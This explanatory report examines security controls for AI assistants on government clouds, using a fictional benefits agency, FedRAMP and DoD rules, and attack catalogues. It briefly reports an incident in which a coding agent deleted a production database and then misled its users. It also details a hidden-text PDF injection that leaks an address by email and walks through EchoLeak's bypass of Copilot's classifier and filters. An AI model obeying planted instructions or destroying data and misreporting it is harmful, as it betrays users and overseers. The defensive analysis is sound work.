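# Security of AI systems on government clouds: infrastructure, container and data-handling controls

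## What are the parts of a language model service on a government cloud, and who might attack it?

A government cloud is cloud computing that a government has approved for its own data, sometimes in regions or networks separate from commercial customers. Agencies use it to store tax records, case files and defence plans, and now also to run large language models, which are programs that take in text and write text in reply. When OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise had gained a US federal authorization, it listed permit processing, letters to residents, public health analysis and translation among the jobs agencies already give to AI.

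Much of what protects a language model service is ordinary cloud security, such as patched machines, encrypted disks and tight control of accounts. The service also needs newer protections because the software behaves differently. Unlike a benefits database, which simply returns the same record each time it gets the same query, a language model may answer the same question in different ways, responds to plain-text instructions, and often has connections to document stores and to tools that take actions. According to CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), which adapts a widely used set of security controls (required safeguards) to AI, these differences shift the main points of attack toward the text the model reads, the tools it can use, the data it can expose and the supply chain behind it.

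### One request, from login to log

A fictional benefits agency gives its caseworkers an AI assistant that reads claimants' files, searches a library of policy manuals and can send email. The files hold medical letters, payslips and bank details, which are all controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning information that is not secret but that US rules still protect. Claimants supplied many of these documents, so much of what the assistant reads comes from people the agency has never vetted.

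The agency wrote the application and hosts it in a cloud provider's government region, where it also rents access to a model. A caseworker asks the assistant to check whether a new doctor's letter changes a claim and, if it does, to email the claimant the next steps.

1. She logs in. The agency's own identity service checks her smart card and issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that records who she is and which claims she may open. The only data at this point are her identity and her permissions.

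2. Her question goes to the application, a web program that the agency maintains on rented machines. The question already contains CUI, since it names a claimant. The application has to compare her token with the claim number here, because the model has no dependable way of doing it later.

3. The application fetches the claim file and searches the policy library. This is retrieval: fetching documents from a store and adding them to what the model reads. The search usually runs on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that a question about "illness" also finds a rule about "sickness". The data present are the whole claim file, the policy passages and the search index. The cloud provider runs the database software, while the agency decides what goes into it and who may read it.

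4. The application assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads for one answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, illustrate this with a financial assistant. Its context holds a standing instruction from the developer (the system prompt), an earlier question about a company's income with its answer, two retrieved documents, and a new question about "their" cash flow, which makes sense only because the earlier exchange is there too. The benefits assistant's context also holds descriptions of its tools. The agency runs this step, and nowhere else does so much sensitive text sit in one block. Instructions and documents share that block, which is what makes prompt injection possible.

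5. The application sends the context over an encrypted connection to the inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The server commonly runs in a container, a packaged program with its own partition of an operating system that still shares the host's kernel, the core of that system. The cloud provider operates all this, possibly for several tenants at once, a tenant being one customer among several that share a cloud service. The server handles the context and the emerging answer in readable form.

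6. A GPU, a processor suited to the huge number of multiplications a model needs, does the computing. Its memory holds the weights and the values it has calculated from the claimant's file. The machine belongs to the cloud provider, whose staff maintain it.

7. The model's first output is a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the email tool, an address and a message. The model cannot send anything by itself. The application reads the request and passes it to the agency's mail server, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Vassilev and colleagues define an agent by this loop: software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on its output and feeds the results back. The data here are the claimant's address, the message and the credential that opens the mail server. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit, includes the warning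 that agents may hold tools their users cannot reach directly. An email is also a form of egress, traffic that leaves the system, and it is one of the routes for stolen data in MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*.

8. The application shows the caseworker an answer, which now contains a summary of someone's medical condition. The agency runs both the application and her laptop.

9. The application, the inference server and the mail server each write a log. If the application's log keeps full prompts, it is a second copy of the claim file, often with different people able to read it. The agency and the cloud provider each operate their own logs.

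Although the caseworker saw only one question and one answer, parts of a claimant's file passed through the document store, the application's memory, the inference server, the GPU and the mail server, and perhaps several logs.

### Three arrangements and the division of responsibility

The request path stays much the same from agency to agency. What changes is who runs each stretch of it.

The quickest arrangement is to buy a vendor's chatbot as a finished service, such as ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI gives agencies a package of evidence to review, including a statement of the customer's duties. The authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise also covers OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs call its models, but an agency that uses the API has to build and secure the surrounding application itself.

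The benefits agency, which calls a model through a cloud provider's government region, also runs its own application, while the provider runs the inference server and the hardware. According to the US Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025), Amazon's US GovCloud is physically isolated from the company's commercial regions. This separates the agency's workloads from the general public's, but not from those of other approved customers in the region. An agency can reserve whole machines, but the department advises against this in most cases because it costs more and gives up automatic scaling.

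In the third arrangement, the agency runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The agency chooses the inference server, builds the containers and keeps the system patched, either on rented machines or on its own. Some agencies do this on a network disconnected from the internet. They then have to bring in weights, updates and security fixes by controlled transfer, and they are also responsible for the hardware and the building. Disconnection removes the easiest ways to get stolen data out, but attacks can still arrive in the documents the system is meant to read, such as a claimant's letter.

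Publishing the weights also helps attackers, because anyone who knows which model the agency uses can download a copy and practice attacks on their own computer. With a closed, hosted model, an attacker can usually only send queries. This protection is partial, since Vassilev and colleagues report that attack text developed on open models can transfer to closed ones.

Cloud contracts divide these duties under the shared responsibility model, which the Department of Defense sets out for three types of service. With infrastructure as a service, such as a rented virtual machine, the customer secures the operating system, applications and data. With platform as a service, such as a hosted database, the provider secures the operating system and database software and leaves other tasks to the customer. With software as a service, which is a finished application, the customer has the least to do.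 Language models fit this pattern fairly well. A vendor's chatbot is software as a service, a model in a government region resembles platform as a service, and an open-weight model on rented machines is infrastructure as a service with a great deal of the agency's own software on top.

| Component | Vendor's chatbot | Model in a government region | Open-weight model run by the agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
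| User accounts and permissions | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Application and context assembly | Vendor | Agency | Agency |
| Document store | Vendor runs it, agency fills it | Provider runs it, agency fills and configures it | Agency |
| Tools such as email | Vendor builds the connection, agency switches it on | Agency | Agency |
| Inference server and its container | Vendor | Cloud provider | Agency |
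| Weights | Vendor | Developer supplies them, provider hosts them | Developer publishes them, agency checks and stores them |
| GPU and building | Vendor or its cloud supplier | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, or the agency if disconnected |
| Logs | Vendor, with exports to the agency | Agency and provider | Agency, plus the provider's own on rented machines |

The table shows the usual division of responsibilities, though contracts can change some of them. The top row is the agency's responsibility under every arrangement. The agency decides who may open which file, which documents the assistant can search and whether it may send email. The agency must also configure the services it rents, because encryption and logging may be available but switched off. The Department of Defense lists disabled logging among the most common oversights in the cloud, and it attributes vulnerabilities to customers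 who assume that the provider is handling something that is their own responsibility. For its own systems, the department reserves certain work, including red-team operations (authorized mock attacks), for government staff under all three grades of service.

### Who might attack

The attacker most specific to this kind of system is an outsider who submits a document, such as a claimant or someone posing as one. This attacker never logs in or sees the assistant, and only needs to place text where the model will later read it. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control. The person harmed is often the legitimate user.

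A curious insider, such as a caseworker who wants to read her neighbour's claim, has a valid login and what the same taxonomy calls query access. The assistant may be able to open more files than she can. The system cannot distinguish her from a thief who has her password. The Department of Defense cites a 2024 report by the security firm Red Canary in which the abuse of cloud accounts was the fourth most common technique detected, up sixteenfold in a year.

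The neighbouring tenant is another customer of the same cloud, who may share a physical machine, an inference server or a search index with the agency. Attackers in a shared system may infer information about other customers' documents even where authentication is in place, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

A language model service often has many suppliers, with different organizations collecting the data, training the model, packaging the server and writing the tools. A supplier that an attacker has compromised, or that was malicious from the start, can alter the training data or the weights before the agency receives them. It can also attack later, for example through a remote tool that a user deliberately connected to the agent, which MITRE covers under *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*.

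The cloud operator means the provider's administrators, or an intruder using their accounts. They work beneath the agency's software, on machines that hold claimants' data while the model processes it. On a disconnected network, the agency's own administrators fill this role. The NIST taxonomy concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models, so it is of little help with the operator or the neighbouring tenant, and conventional cloud security has to cover both.

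The last attacker, in a loose sense of the word, is the model itself when it takes actions nobody asked for. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes "rogue agents" among its ten risks and gives an incident at the software company Replit as the example. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a coding agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no adversary, so the case falls outside their scope. The agency should still plan for it, because an email full of medical details does the same damage whether an outsider or a malfunction caused it.

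### The attacks and where they enter

Three catalogues name these attacks. The March 2025 NIST taxonomy has the most careful definitions but covers agents only briefly, and it describes research on their security as still at an early stage. ATLAS is more current. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of joint work with companies, much of it on agents. The July 2026 release sorts techniques under 16 tactics, or attacker aims, and grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized.

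The third catalogue comes from OWASP, an open community of security practitioners that keeps one top-ten list for language model applications and another for agents. For the August 2026 edition of the first list, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place, although according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent prompt injection and to fewer clean exploits reaching public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers were using easier routes, so the first-place ranking rests more on expert judgement than on recorded incidents.

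The table roughly follows a request from login to answer and lists each supply chain attack beside the component it corrupts. It omits two OWASP entries about groups of agents because the benefits agency has only one assistant. It also omits misinformation, which can occur without an attacker.

| Attack | What it is | Enters through | Definition adapted from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent uses inherited or cached credentials to reach more than it should | Login tokens, tool credentials | Sotiropoulos |
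| Direct prompt injection | A user's instructions override the developer's | User's question | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Jailbreak | A prompt or altered weights make the model produce output it should withhold | User's question, weights | MITRE |
| Data leakage | Prompts draw private data out of training data, connected sources or other users' information | User's question | MITRE |
| Hidden context exposure | Users obtain instructions or tool descriptions intended only for the model | Context | SC Media |
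| Indirect prompt injection | A third party plants instructions in material the model will read | Claim files, emails, web pages | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Retrieval poisoning | Planted documents surface in searches and contaminate answers | Document store | MITRE |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer let attackers poison results or extract information | Search index | SC Media |
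| Memory poisoning | False content in an agent's memory steers its later behaviour | Stored memory, context | Sotiropoulos |
| Model extraction | Crafted queries reveal a model's architecture or weights | Inference server | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled requests disrupt the service, run up costs or help copy the model | Inference server, GPU | Infosecurity Magazine |
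| Data poisoning | An attacker inserts or changes training examples | Training data | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Model poisoning | An attacker offers a model with malicious behaviour built in | Weights | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Supply chain tampering | An attacker alters or replaces third-party models, adapters or other components | Weights, containers, software packages | SC Media |
| Poisoned tool | A tool injects instructions into the agent or sets off its other tools | Tool connection | MITRE |
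| Exfiltration through a tool | A seemingly legitimate action, such as an email, carries data out | Tool call | MITRE |
| Excessive agency | Too much functionality, permission or autonomy turns bad output into damaging action | Tool permissions | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Unexpected code execution | Crafted or poisoned input leads an agent to generate or run unsafe code | Tool call | Sotiropoulos |
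| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without adequate checks | Answer | Sotiropoulos |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Misleading output persuades a person to approve something harmful | Answer | Sotiropoulos |
| Rogue agent | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its intended goals | Model, tool call | Sotiropoulos |

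## What does a government security authorization check, and what does it leave out?

Before the benefits agency can load real claim files into its assistant, one of its officials has to sign a security authorization, which is a decision, based on assessed evidence, that a system may handle government data. US agencies call it an authorization to operate. The official who signs accepts the remaining risk, so the evidence has to cover unfixed flaws as well as fixed ones.

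The agency first rates the harm that would result if the system leaked its data, corrupted it or went offline. This rating (low, moderate or high) sets a starting list of controls. A store of medical letters and bank details would probably rate moderate. The controls come from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that gives each one a code. AC-6 is least privilege, SC-7 is protection of the system's boundary, and SC-7(10) extends SC-7 to preventing data theft. The agency draws an authorization boundary around all the components that the authorization covers and puts the controls in place inside it. After an assessor tests the controls, the authorizing official can refuse, approve, or approve with a tracked list of flaws still to fix. Monitoring continues afterwards, and a large enough change to the system requires a new decision.

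The agency cannot inspect its cloud provider's data centres itself, so it relies on FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP reviews the evidence about a service once so that many agencies can reuse the review. The agency then inherits some of the provider's controls, which means it counts them towards its own authorization without building them.

Even when a service is certified, FedRAMP's rules on agency use (FedRAMP, 2026) require each agency to complete its own authorization for any system that uses the service, and to work through the provider's configuration guide. The agency may ask clarifying questions, but it may not demand evidence beyond FedRAMP's own requirements unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This limit follows from a legal presumption that a certification is adequate, and it spares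 providers a different questionnaire from every customer.

### The 2026 rules and the four classes

The current rules grew out of a July 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the memorandum directed the programme to expand its marketplace quickly, automate its reviews, and avoid pushing commercial providers to build separate government versions of their products. A certified service may therefore be the same one that a company's ordinary customers use, running outside any government region.

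FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, published on 24 June, cover two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, requires a written account of each control in a long list from SP 800-53. The newer type, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes that the provider must show to be true, increasingly through automated checks. Services that already hold a certification must follow the new rules from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until their first independent assessment after that date.

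FedRAMP also replaced "authorization" with "certification" in May 2026 and swapped the low, moderate and high labels on services for Classes A to D, according to the programme's changelog. "Certification" is the better word, since only an agency authorizes anything. The class letters are more confusing. In its guidance on classes, FedRAMP tells agencies not to read them as one-for-one replacements for the old levels, because a class describes how much assurance information a provider has committed to supply. But in a July blog post, FedRAMP (2026) described Class C as replacing the moderate level.

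The table below combines the opening dates from that post, the certification requirements from FedRAMP (2026), and the early November counts from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Nearest older label | Automated checks for each indicator | Record of past results | Fresh independent assessment | State of 20x certification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
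| A | "FedRAMP Ready" | Optional | Optional | Optional | Opened 3 August 2026; seven services |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended | Recommended | Required | Opened 31 August 2026; none in full, 12 from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | At least two | Six months | Required | Opened 31 August 2026; one in full, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | At least four | 18 months | Required | Pilot planned for late 2026 |

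Class A is a light test. A provider can enter using another recent audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It then has to address only seven of the 46 indicators, including limits on network traffic and the encryption of information, but not least privilege or either of the indicators on supply chain risk. Agencies are not supposed to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless its provider is actively seeking a higher class. Class A is therefore suitable for a trial at the benefits agency with invented claimants, but it is a poor basis for trusting a service with real files.

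The record of past results is also weaker than it looks for a new service, because a provider that has not been running long enough to build that record can still obtain Class C or D if it has the measurements in place and agrees to maintain them. Higher classes have stricter duties after authorization. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the first report of a serious incident in a Class D system is due within 15 minutes, while the first report of a minor incident in Class A or B is due within a full business day.

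Class D is for data whose compromise could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life. In its September proposal, FedRAMP expected the 20x version to give more assurance than the Rev5 version, and expected few commercial services to pay for it.

### Which AI services have a certification

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, obtained the first full 20x Class C certification, announced around the start of November 2026. At that point OpenAI's ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B. Some of Anthropic's products were among nearly 100 that had begun the process. These certifications cover the vendors' own services. An agency that rents a model through a larger cloud provider depends on that provider's certification and has to check that it covers the model service. Since 10 November, the FedRAMP marketplace has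 listed the covered services, with dates, on each product's page.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritize conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers, and in September it added ChatGPT Enterprise to the priority list. To qualify, a service needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, and a place on a government purchasing schedule. It also needed a realistic prospect of meeting FedRAMP's 20x requirements within two months, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers.

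It also had to guarantee data separation, meaning that "any model information from training on customer data" could not leave the customer's environment without the customer's authorization. The wording permits training on an agency's data, provided that the results stay with the agency. The condition addresses leaks in which a model trained on one customer's data reveals some of it to another customer. It does not cover a caseworker who gets the assistant to show her a neighbour's claim, or an assistant that emails a file to the wrong person. The condition governed entry to the priority queue, so some certified AI services may not have accepted it. Contract terms usually determine what a vendor may do with prompts.

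Perplexity's certification leaves a different gap because it does not cover the content of the web pages the service fetches. Will reports that the certification lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use the company's enterprise product, including live web search. Anyone can write a web page, and a page the service fetches can carry an indirect prompt injection into the context. The certification does give an agency good reason to trust the machines that fetch the page.

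The assessed boundary determines what a certification covers. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This appears to include a hosted model's weights, since tampering with them could corrupt every answer. The provider must also document how and why it uses the outside services it depends on, and what reduces the risk. The suppliers of these services do not need to be certified themselves. The marketplace now lists certified and uncertified suppliers separately, and these lists are worth checking before an agency buys a chatbot that passes queries to other companies.

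FedRAMP does not cover software that a provider delivers for an agency to install and run itself, nor does it cover the benefits agency's own application. If the agency ran an open-weight model on rented machines, the provider's certification would cover the machines, but the agency's own authorization would have to cover the inference server, the containers and the weights.

### The indicators applied to the assistant

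FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators, most of them a single sentence long, under ten headings and links all but one to related SP 800-53 controls. None of them mentions prompt injection, jailbreaks, training-data poisoning, model extraction or any other attack specific to AI. The indicators bind the provider, but the benefits agency meets many of the same controls when it authorizes its own application, so each indicator below affects both.

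One indicator, on restricting network traffic, requires the provider to keep checking that its machines limit both inbound and outbound connections. The assistant's inference server should therefore accept requests only from approved sources and be unable to open its own connections to the wider internet. The agency would do the same for its application, which needs to reach only the document store, the model and the mail server. Related controls include SC-7(5), which blocks all traffic that nobody has approved, and, since a revision on 13 October 2026, SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration. These measures would stop malicious software on the server from sending claim files to an unknown address. They would do much less to stop the assistant from following instructions in a doctor's letter to email a file to a stranger, because the mail server is an approved destination and the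 message looks like any other.

Least privilege gives more protection against an injected instruction, because tight permissions limit the damage even if the model obeys it completely. This indicator concerns whether "each user or device can only access the resources they need", and a companion indicator extends this to non-user accounts and services, such as the assistant. The agency's application should open claim files with the caseworker's permissions and only for the length of her request. Its mail credential should only allow sending, perhaps only to the address already on the claimant's record. An application with one master credential for every claim would be hard to defend under either indicator, though neither specifies how narrow the permissions must be.

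Two indicators cover supply chain risk. The first calls for the provider to continually identify, review and mitigate potential risks, and the second calls for automatic monitoring of third-party software for newly found vulnerabilities. For the assistant, they cover the inference server, its container, the software libraries, the search index and the email connector. Monitoring works well for ordinary code because researchers publish numbered vulnerabilities that a scanner can match against an inventory. Model weights are harder to check because no list of known vulnerabilities will reveal that somebody trained a model to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase. Another indicator requires cryptographic integrity checks, which would show that nobody had changed the weights since the developer signed them, but a model that was already malicious when signed would still pass.

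Another indicator requires automatic, continuous testing of changes throughout deployment. For a conventional program, a team can specify the correct output for each input and check it at every release. An AI system with a new model version, a changed system prompt or a new tool can pass such tests and still respond differently to a hostile letter. The provider could meet this indicator with tests that confirm the server starts, answers and logs correctly. It could also test a set of known prompt injections, but the indicator does not require this. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* describes this as the general approach of the 2026 rules, which largely let providers define and justify their own methods. The agency should therefore find out what the tests contain before it gives the indicator much weight.

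### The Defense Department's levels and its guide to AI

The US Defense Department (DoD) adds its own grades, called impact levels (ILs), based on how sensitive the data is. IL2 is for public information, IL4 for CUI, IL5 for unclassified data that needs stronger protection, and IL6 for data up to Secret. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) treats a FedRAMP authorization (the term then in use) as equivalent to IL2 and requires additional defence controls for IL4. The Defense Information Systems Agency can issue a provisional authorization for a cloud service, and a military organization then builds its own authorization on top. Because the levels grade the data and the hosting, the same model could be equally vulnerable to a planted instruction at IL2 and IL6.

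The guide, issued in July 2025, is useful mainly because it separates an AI system's infrastructure layer, which supplies computing, storage, networks and security monitoring, from the model that runs on it. The infrastructure layer has the authorization boundary and needs the authorization, while the model needs only an assessment, whose results go into the infrastructure's file. Those results should cover where the model came from, how its developer trained it, and what scans and security tests found. Connections to systems outside the boundary need a written agreement, so the benefits agency's link to a separately authorized mail server would need one if the agency followed defence practice.

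Adding a model to an approved system typically will not require a new authorization unless the authorizing official decides that the risk has changed. This is practical because new models appear often, but it also means that a much more capable model, or one that is much easier to mislead, can be added on the basis of a loosely defined assessment. The guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on what evidence is sufficient. It also says that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions.

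Inheritance works well for some controls and hardly at all for others. The guide's list of priority controls for deployed systems has separate columns for the infrastructure layer and the model. The table below shows how the work for seven of these controls would usually divide if the benefits agency rented a model in a government region.

| Control | Where DoD assigns it | What the agency inherits | What the agency still has to do |
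| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PE-2, physical access authorization | Infrastructure | Nearly everything | Review the provider's evidence |
| SC-28, protection of information at rest | Infrastructure | Encrypted storage | Switch it on and control who can use the keys |
| SI-2, flaw remediation | Both | Patches for the hosts and inference server | Patch the application and its libraries |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Both | A guarded network around the inference server | Limit what the application can reach |
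| AC-3, access enforcement | Both | Barriers against other tenants | Check which claims each caseworker may open |
| SI-10, information input validation | Both | Rejection of malformed requests | Decide how to treat text in claimants' documents |
| SI-15, information output filtering | Both | Possibly a general content filter | Check answers and tool calls before anything acts on them |

The agency inherits less from the provider as the table moves from physical security to controls that depend on what the data means. A provider can secure a data centre for every customer at once, but it cannot know that a particular caseworker should not see a certain claim, or that a sentence in a medical letter is really an instruction to the model. The guide also assigns the model an extension of SI-10 called predictable behaviour, which in SP 800-53 means responding to invalid input in an expected, documented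 way. This is easy for a form field that accepts only dates, but for a language model it is hard even to say which medical letters count as invalid input.

The guide's appendix maps attacks to controls only loosely. For deployed systems, it lists 23 threats, drawn largely from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, including model extraction, evasion, denial of service and "injection attacks". A single entry covers all 23, directing organizations to secure the environment with configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The long list of controls that follows applies to the whole deployment phase, so a reader cannot tell which control is supposed to stop which attack. The appendix never names prompt injection, and "injection attacks" could equally mean the older kind, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The department presents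 the appendix as a reasonable starting point, which is fair. A security team could use the list to check for omissions, but it would have to work out for itself how to defend against prompt injection from a hostile document.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is developing overlays to match controls more closely to attacks. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system by adding some controls, rewording others and giving extra guidance on how to apply them. In *COSAiS Use Cases*, which briefly describes the planned overlays, NIST says that the existing catalogue gives AI systems a common technical foundation, using methods similar to those for any other software.

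NIST's project page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of 29 September 2026 has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to cover five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The benefits agency would need the overlay for assistants and also the one for agents, because its assistant can send email.

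Neither had appeared when NIST last updated the page, on 20 October 2026. The page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or rank job applicants. In it, NIST (2026) planned to release public drafts of a general volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents were to follow, in that order. NIST planned to finalize everything in 2027 if resources allowed.

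The outline still shows what the agency could eventually expect. Each control would list the identifier of the attack it addresses, taken from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. FedRAMP's indicators and the Defense Department's appendix both lack this link. Some of the guidance is also concrete. Under least privilege, NIST suggests giving inference services and monitoring agents their own identities instead of shared ones, and restricting each to specific data and computing resources. Under impact analysis, it warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.

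Some of the sample guidance will need rethinking before it can apply to language models. For one control, NIST proposes inspecting input for system commands, much as software detects database injection. That can work where commands have a recognizable form, but an instruction in a claimant's letter is written in ordinary English, like the rest of the letter. NIST has asked reviewers whether the overlays need controls that SP 800-53 does not contain, which suggests it thinks the existing catalogue may be incomplete.

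### The UK, Australia and the EU

Other governments divide the work of assessing cloud security differently. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre publishes cloud security principles, and each department judges a service against them, relying partly on the supplier's own assertions. Australia's process is closer to that of the US. Assessors endorsed by its signals intelligence agency examine a cloud service against the government's *Information Security Manual*, and an official in each agency then decides whether to authorize its use. In the EU, national schemes such as Germany's C5 and France's SecNumCloud have served this purpose while member states negotiated a common scheme. Like FedRAMP, all of these mainly cover the cloud service.

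ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard developed from a British government code of practice, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It includes indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI. Meeting the standard does not authorize a cloud service to hold government data, so an agency could use it only as a supplement, for example by writing its requirements into a contract.

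### Faster certification and the behaviour of models

The case for fast authorization is fairly strong. FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. AI products change so quickly that a review lasting years would approve a version nobody uses any more. Delay can also weaken security if staff who cannot get an approved assistant paste case files into an unapproved one. The 20x evidence may also be better than what it replaces. A written description of access rules can be out of date by the time an assessor reads it, whereas an automated check can catch the ordinary failures that expose government data, such as a storage bucket left open to the public, on the day they happen.

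There is good reason to worry that people will mistake a certificate for the cloud for a judgement on the model, since a service could satisfy all 46 indicators and still follow instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Slowing the process down would not fix this. The older Rev5 process draws on the same catalogue of controls, and a review under it could take far longer without anyone testing the chatbot with a hostile document. Neither process requires such a test, and FedRAMP could add one to the fast process as easily as to the slow one.

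The presumption of adequacy and the limit on extra demands both rest on the assumption that FedRAMP has already collected the evidence that matters. It mostly has for encryption and patching, but prompt injection results are outside the standard package. An agency that wants to make them a condition of purchase needs a senior official to declare a demonstrable need. Few agencies are likely to do this when a vendor can show its certificate.

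The government does plan to examine some models directly, but for a different danger. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this as a basis for compulsory licensing. It also directs officials to prioritise the cyber defence of federal systems. A model's skill at breaking into computers is a poor guide to how easily a letter can mislead it, and a very capable model might be either harder or easier to fool.

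For now, the agency's authorizing official makes the decision. FedRAMP's limit applies to demands on certified providers, but the assistant's application belongs to the agency. So the official can refuse to sign until someone has run hostile letters through the whole system, with the email tool on, and recorded what emails it sent.

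## How does prompt injection work, and how well do filters and training stop it?

A prompt injection can be direct, typed in by a user, or indirect, planted in a document, email or web page that the model reads. A caseworker who tells the benefits assistant to ignore its rules and show her a neighbour's claim is attempting a direct injection. The application can stop her by checking her permissions before it fetches anything. Indirect injection is harder to stop because the user has done nothing wrong and the hostile text arrives with the agency's ordinary correspondence.

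### One stream of tokens

A language model processes tokens, which are short pieces of text converted to numbers (unrelated to login tokens). The application converts the system prompt, the caseworker's question and the doctor's letter into one long sequence of tokens. It inserts special markers to show where each part begins, but these are also tokens in the sequence. Developers train models to give more weight to text that follows the system marker, and models strongly tend to do so. However, nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in the letter from changing what the model does next.

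Programmers largely solved the similar problem of database injection by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data such as a surname as a command. Current language models have no separate channel for data. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from the NIST centre that tests AI models, traces the weakness to designs that combine a developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input.

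Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not help much, because the assistant is supposed to use some of those instructions. A policy manual consists largely of instructions, and a claimant's letter may reasonably ask for a reply by email.

Suppose a man wants his former partner's new address. He poses as her and uploads a PDF of a doctor's letter to her claim. The visible text describes a back injury. Below the signature, in tiny white type, he has added a fake processing rule that requires staff to email the claimant's contact details to a "verification" address before they assess the letter. Software that extracts text from PDFs generally ignores colour and size, so the rule comes out looking like the rest of the letter.

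The caseworker asks the assistant whether the new letter changes the claim. The application confirms that she may open the claim, retrieves the file and places the letter in the model's context, next to the claimant's current address. The model then produces a call to the email tool with the address filled in. The application sends the email and runs the model again, and the caseworker receives a sensible summary of a back injury.

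The conventional controls all worked as designed. Encryption protected the letter on disk and in transit, and the application decrypted it because it was authorized to read it. The caseworker's login was genuine, and the network rules allowed the email because it went through the agency's own mail server. A malware scanner would have looked for harmful code, but the PDF contained only a paragraph of English.

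### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a similar attack on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and named it EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), an attacker needed no account and only had to send an employee one email. The attack began when the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email and added it to its context.

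Microsoft had several safeguards against the attack, and the researchers found a gap in each. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, screened incoming text for injections. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human reader. They also wrote that, "for compliance", the answer should not mention the email, which kept the employee from learning where the instructions had come from.

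Copilot could not send email itself, so the injected instructions made it write a web address containing confidential data into its answer. The owner of the web server can read the data as soon as anyone's browser requests that address. Copilot's output filter removed ordinary links but missed a link format that puts the address on a separate line below the text.

At this stage the employee still had to click the link. The researchers removed that step by having Copilot present the address as an image, which the chat window loads automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The chat window contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server, and the employee saw at most a broken image.

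Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and this kind of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some circumstances. These changes close the route that Aim used and make Copilot less likely to encounter hostile text, but they do not separate instructions from data inside the model.

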